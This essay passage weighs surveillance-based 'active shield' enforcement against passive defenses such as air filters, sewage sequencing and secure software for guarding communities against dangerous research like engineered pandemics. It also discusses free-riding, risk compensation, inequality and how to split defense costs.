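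2. Detection. The software raises an alarm if the record meets criteria that the communities agreed on beforehand. They would have to agree on what counts as dangerous, ideally by simulating new technologies before anyone could build them. The laboratory might also tamper with the sensor, so the system needs some way to check its readings.
3. Enforcement. Machines step in, perhaps by locking the synthesizer, or by sending robots if the staff resist. Anyone could inspect the rules the machines follow. Any machine able to kill would carry a recorder, and its footage would become public after a delay, which might be 20 years at first.
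4. Mutual checks. Separate parties run different parts of the shield, and each part watches the others. If one part uses force illegally, the rest combine to shut it down.

The Foresight Institute expects this to require "almost unimaginable surveillance levels". Inspectors can look for nuclear weapons without intruding much on private life, because ordinary people have no reason to handle uranium. Dangerous biology can happen in a small room with equipment that has many innocent uses, so the sensors might have to monitor people's homes.

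Even a very accurate system would raise many false alarms. If it watched 8 billion people and wrongly accused one in a million each day, it would make 8,000 false accusations a day, or about 2.9 million a year. With eight real attempts a year, that would be about 365,000 false alarms per attempt. People would have to check the alarms before any robot acted, so they would see the private data after all.

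Mutual checks also work better against some abuses than others. The other operators can see an illegal attack but not a secret leak of private data, and the encryption that protects people's privacy also makes a leak harder to notice.

The checks depend on the operators failing independently. If ten operators each have an independent 1 per cent chance of going rogue in a given year, the chance that six or more go rogue in the same year is about 1 in 5 billion. But if all ten run the same software, and each year someone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw that gives control of every copy, the chance of losing the whole shield within 50 years is about 5 per cent. A shared, open set of rules is easier to inspect, but each operator should probably write its own software to carry them out.

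Nobody has a good plan for getting from today's world to such a shield. Whoever finished one first could disable everyone else's weapons, so rivals would have a reason to attack before it was ready. The United States and China would also have to give up a good deal of military power. The Foresight Institute says it has "no simple answer" to the danger of a first strike, and admits to a "great fear" that the shield would itself be "a permanent military takeover".

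Authorities that could choose restraint have not always done so. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, built a prototype called ThinThread that kept its data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect someone of a serious crime. The agency canceled it and eventually used a system without those protections.

The Foresight Institute would still try to build the shield, because it expects automated surveillance and enforcement to come anyway and thinks a system with internal checks is better than one without. This argument is only as strong as that expectation, and it is weaker for any danger that communities can handle without surveillance.

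### Defenses that watch nobody

Passive defenses, such as air filters and secure software, stay in place and block harm when it arrives. They work without identifying anyone, so no official has to decide who is a threat.

| Defense | Information it collects about people | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor air filters | None | Hardly at all, apart from selling faulty ones |
| Secure software | None needed | A supplier could send out a malicious update |
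| Sewage sequencing | Which infections are present in a population | Officials could sample one building to find out about its residents |
| Active shield | Potentially, what everybody does with dangerous equipment | Whoever controlled it could spy on or attack anyone |

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many useful projects of this kind need "zero authoritarianism" and perhaps $5 billion of government money at most. But passive defenses may not be enough alone. He imagined a plague in which each case infects 18 others, and thought filtering indoor air might cut this to nine or fewer. At nine, the outbreak would still grow quickly, and people would need masks, tests or vaccines to cut transmission another ninefold.

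*The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), an article from AEI, a US think tank that favors free markets, also argues for resilience over control. It recommends early warning systems instead of "omniscient surveillance", and points out that mass surveillance failed to prevent terrorist attacks from Boston to Paris. That evidence is one-sided, because the public hears about attacks that succeed but seldom about those that police stop. The article also credits competitive markets with the mRNA vaccines against Covid. But governments funded much of the underlying research and ordered doses in advance, so the vaccines also support the case for public spending on defense.

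Early warning can turn into surveillance. Sewage testing can reveal who is ill or takes drugs in a house of ten, though it reveals almost nothing about any one resident of a city of a million. Small communities are more exposed than cities, so one with 200 members might reasonably insist on mixing its samples with its neighbors' before anyone tests them.

Passive defenses therefore preserve more freedom than active ones, but they still cost money and depend on people using them. In a world of autonomous communities, some can't afford the equipment, some won't pay for it, some will refuse to use it, and some may become careless.

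### Communities that don't pay

If a hundred communities share a defense, each would like the others to pay for it. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of defense. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished between "best-shot" goods, where only the most successful effort counts, and "weakest-link" goods, where the least effort sets the level for everyone. A vaccine design is a best-shot good, because one that works is enough for everyone. Keeping an outbreak off a continent is close to a weakest-link good, because a single unguarded port can let it in. The communities should therefore pool money for the best vaccine design team, but to keep outbreaks out they should help the worst-defended port.

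The communities could raise the money through conditional pledges. For the $10 million warning system, which would be worth $500,000 to each of them, each could pledge $125,000 on condition that at least 80 sign. No community would then risk paying for a system that never gets built. But each may still hope to be one of the 20 that don't sign, and if more than 20 refuse, the plan collapses. A compulsory levy of $100,000 per community would be more reliable, though it would add a requirement to the shared minimal framework.

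Someone also has to decide which defenses to fund. Buterin cites a study in which people said they would pay roughly $80 to save birds, whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000. He therefore proposes "deep funding", which asks jurors easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models estimate the remaining comparisons, and the models that best match the jurors get the most weight. This could help money reach obscure but essential work, such as software that one volunteer maintains. Deep funding doesn't raise the money, though, so the communities would still need pledges or a levy.

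### Communities that refuse

A community might pay its share and still reject masks, vaccines or software updates. As in the masking example, neighbors can sometimes control a disease among themselves even if one community refuses to protect itself. A community that refuses to secure its computers can cause more trouble for outsiders. In 2016, criminals took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, many of which still had their factory passwords, and used them to knock major websites offline. The owners usually didn't notice, so they had little reason to secure their devices.

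The remedy should target the harm that spreads beyond the community. Neighbors can test travelers at the border, or block traffic from infected machines, without telling residents how to live. Rules for sellers can also replace rules for users. Since 2024, Britain has banned the sale of connected devices with easily guessed default passwords, which protects outsiders without home inspections. If these measures work, compulsory vaccination or software updates would fail the necessity test.

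Compulsion can also weaken later defenses. Buterin thinks that forced social distancing and vaccine mandates during Covid led to a political backlash that may last for decades. A government that forces people to accept one vaccine may find fewer volunteers for the next, so it may do better to bring vaccines to people's homes, pay them for lost work and let them choose among several vaccines. The framework might also have to guarantee at least access to treatment for children whose parents refuse on their behalf.

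### When protection makes people careless

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that US car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. Seat belts and stronger cars made crashes less deadly for the people inside, but he thought drivers had responded by taking more risks, and that extra pedestrian deaths had offset the lives saved. Economists call this response risk compensation.

Laboratories could react in the same way. In the earlier example, 5 releases over 50 years each killed a million outsiders. If better defenses halve the deaths from each release, total deaths still depend on how many releases occur.

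| Expected releases over 50 years | Deaths per release | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5, without the defenses | 1 million | 5 million |
| 5 | 500,000 | 2.5 million |
| 7.5 | 500,000 | 3.75 million |
| 10 | 500,000 | 5 million |
| 15 | 500,000 | 7.5 million |

If defenses halve the harm from each release but the number of releases doubles, expected deaths stay the same, and the communities have still paid for the defenses. Defenses that reduce the harm from each release by some factor save lives only if the number of releases grows by a smaller factor, whether that growth comes from carelessness or from lifting a restriction.

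Later evidence suggests that risk compensation is usually partial. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied US states that had made seat belts compulsory at different times. They found that the laws saved lives overall, though fewer than the government had expected, and no significant sign that drivers became more reckless. Studies of PrEP, a drug that prevents HIV, have often found that people who take it use condoms less and catch more of some other infections, but new HIV infections still fell where many people took it.

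Nobody has comparable data for laboratories, and the comparison with drivers is imperfect. A driver who speeds also risks his own life, while a laboratory whose neighbors have masks might risk mainly its funding and reputation, so it could have more reason to neglect safety. But its own staff would still be the first to catch the virus.

The communities could guard against carelessness by penalizing escapes as well as damage. If a virus gets out and the neighbors' filters stop it, the laboratory should pay much the same fine as if people had fallen ill, since it had no control over the filters. Laboratories would then have a reason to hide small accidents, so the fine should be lower for those that report them promptly and much higher for those that conceal them.

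### Communities that can't afford protection

A large fall in total deaths can hide inequality between communities. Suppose there are a hundred communities of a million people each, and an outbreak would kill 10,000 people in every one, or a million altogether. Ninety communities buy defenses that prevent 99 per cent of their deaths, and ten are too poor to buy any. Total deaths fall by 89 per cent, to 109,000, but 100,000 of those deaths are in the ten poor communities. Someone looking only at the total might judge the defenses a great success and lift the restriction.

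Chandler (2019), in *Security through societal resilience*, argues that resilience programs often put the burden of adapting on people who are already marginalized, and treat a crisis's effects but not its causes. He is writing mainly about climate change and international aid, and some of his claims are sweeping. But his main complaint, that calling a disaster an outside shock hides the fact that someone caused it, applies well to dangerous research. If a rich community's laboratory leaks, a program that teaches its poor neighbors to cope leaves the laboratory out of the discussion.

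A common fund that guarantees everyone basic protection would be fairly cheap. At Snyder-Beattie's target price of $10, respirators for all 10 million people in the poor communities would cost $100 million, or about $1.10 for each person in the other ninety communities. The richer communities would benefit too, because fewer infected travelers would arrive. Buterin wants vaccines and other defenses to be open source, so that people can make them locally without anyone's permission. Open sourcing would reduce the obstacles posed by patents and secrecy, but a poor community would still need equipment and trained staff.

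### Who should pay?

Restrictions on dangerous research fall mainly on the few communities that want to do it and on patients who might have benefited from the results. If the world relies on defense instead, everyone has a duty to help pay for it, including people who never wanted a laboratory near them.

A community that wants to do the research could more reasonably accept the payment than a ban. Money can be divided into fair shares, and the community keeps the work its members may have come together to do. Others can confirm a payment from a bank record, whereas checking compliance with a ban leads to inspections and perhaps surveillance.

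A community that wants nothing to do with the research has reason to prefer a ban, which barely affects it, to a levy, which takes its money to protect it from a danger that somebody else chose to create. Nozick illustrated this kind of objection by imagining neighbors who set up a public address system and assign each resident a day to run it. He argued that you don't owe them a day of your time, even if you have enjoyed listening. The analogy works less well for protection against natural pandemics, which threaten everyone and are nobody's choice, but it seems quite strong for defenses needed only because of a neighbor's experiments.

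The communities could therefore split the cost of defense according to who causes it. Suppose a hundred equally rich communities spend $1 billion a year on defense, and would spend $600 million of it even without any dangerous research. Each pays $6 million toward that $600 million. They divide the other $400 million in proportion to each community's expected releases. If ten communities account for nine-tenths of these, those ten pay an average of $42 million each, and the other ninety pay an average of about $6.4 million. A community with no laboratory pays only the $6 million.

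This replaces part of the restriction with a charge. One of the ten could save $36 million a year by stopping its dangerous work, and presumably would if it valued the research at less than that. But a very rich community might treat the charge as permission to endanger people, so there should still be a limit on expected deaths that no community may exceed, however much it pays. If no defense could make a danger survivable, payment would protect nobody, and even a dissenting community should accept a restriction that binds everyone equally, such as Buterin's proposed pause in AI computing.

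Some communities might object to how their money is spent. One that opposes animal experiments, for instance, could reasonably refuse to fund vaccines developed through them. Switzerland faces a similar problem because it conscripts men into its army. It lets conscientious objectors do a longer civilian service instead, and most men who do neither pay an extra tax. The hundred communities could likewise let objectors spend their share on air filters instead.
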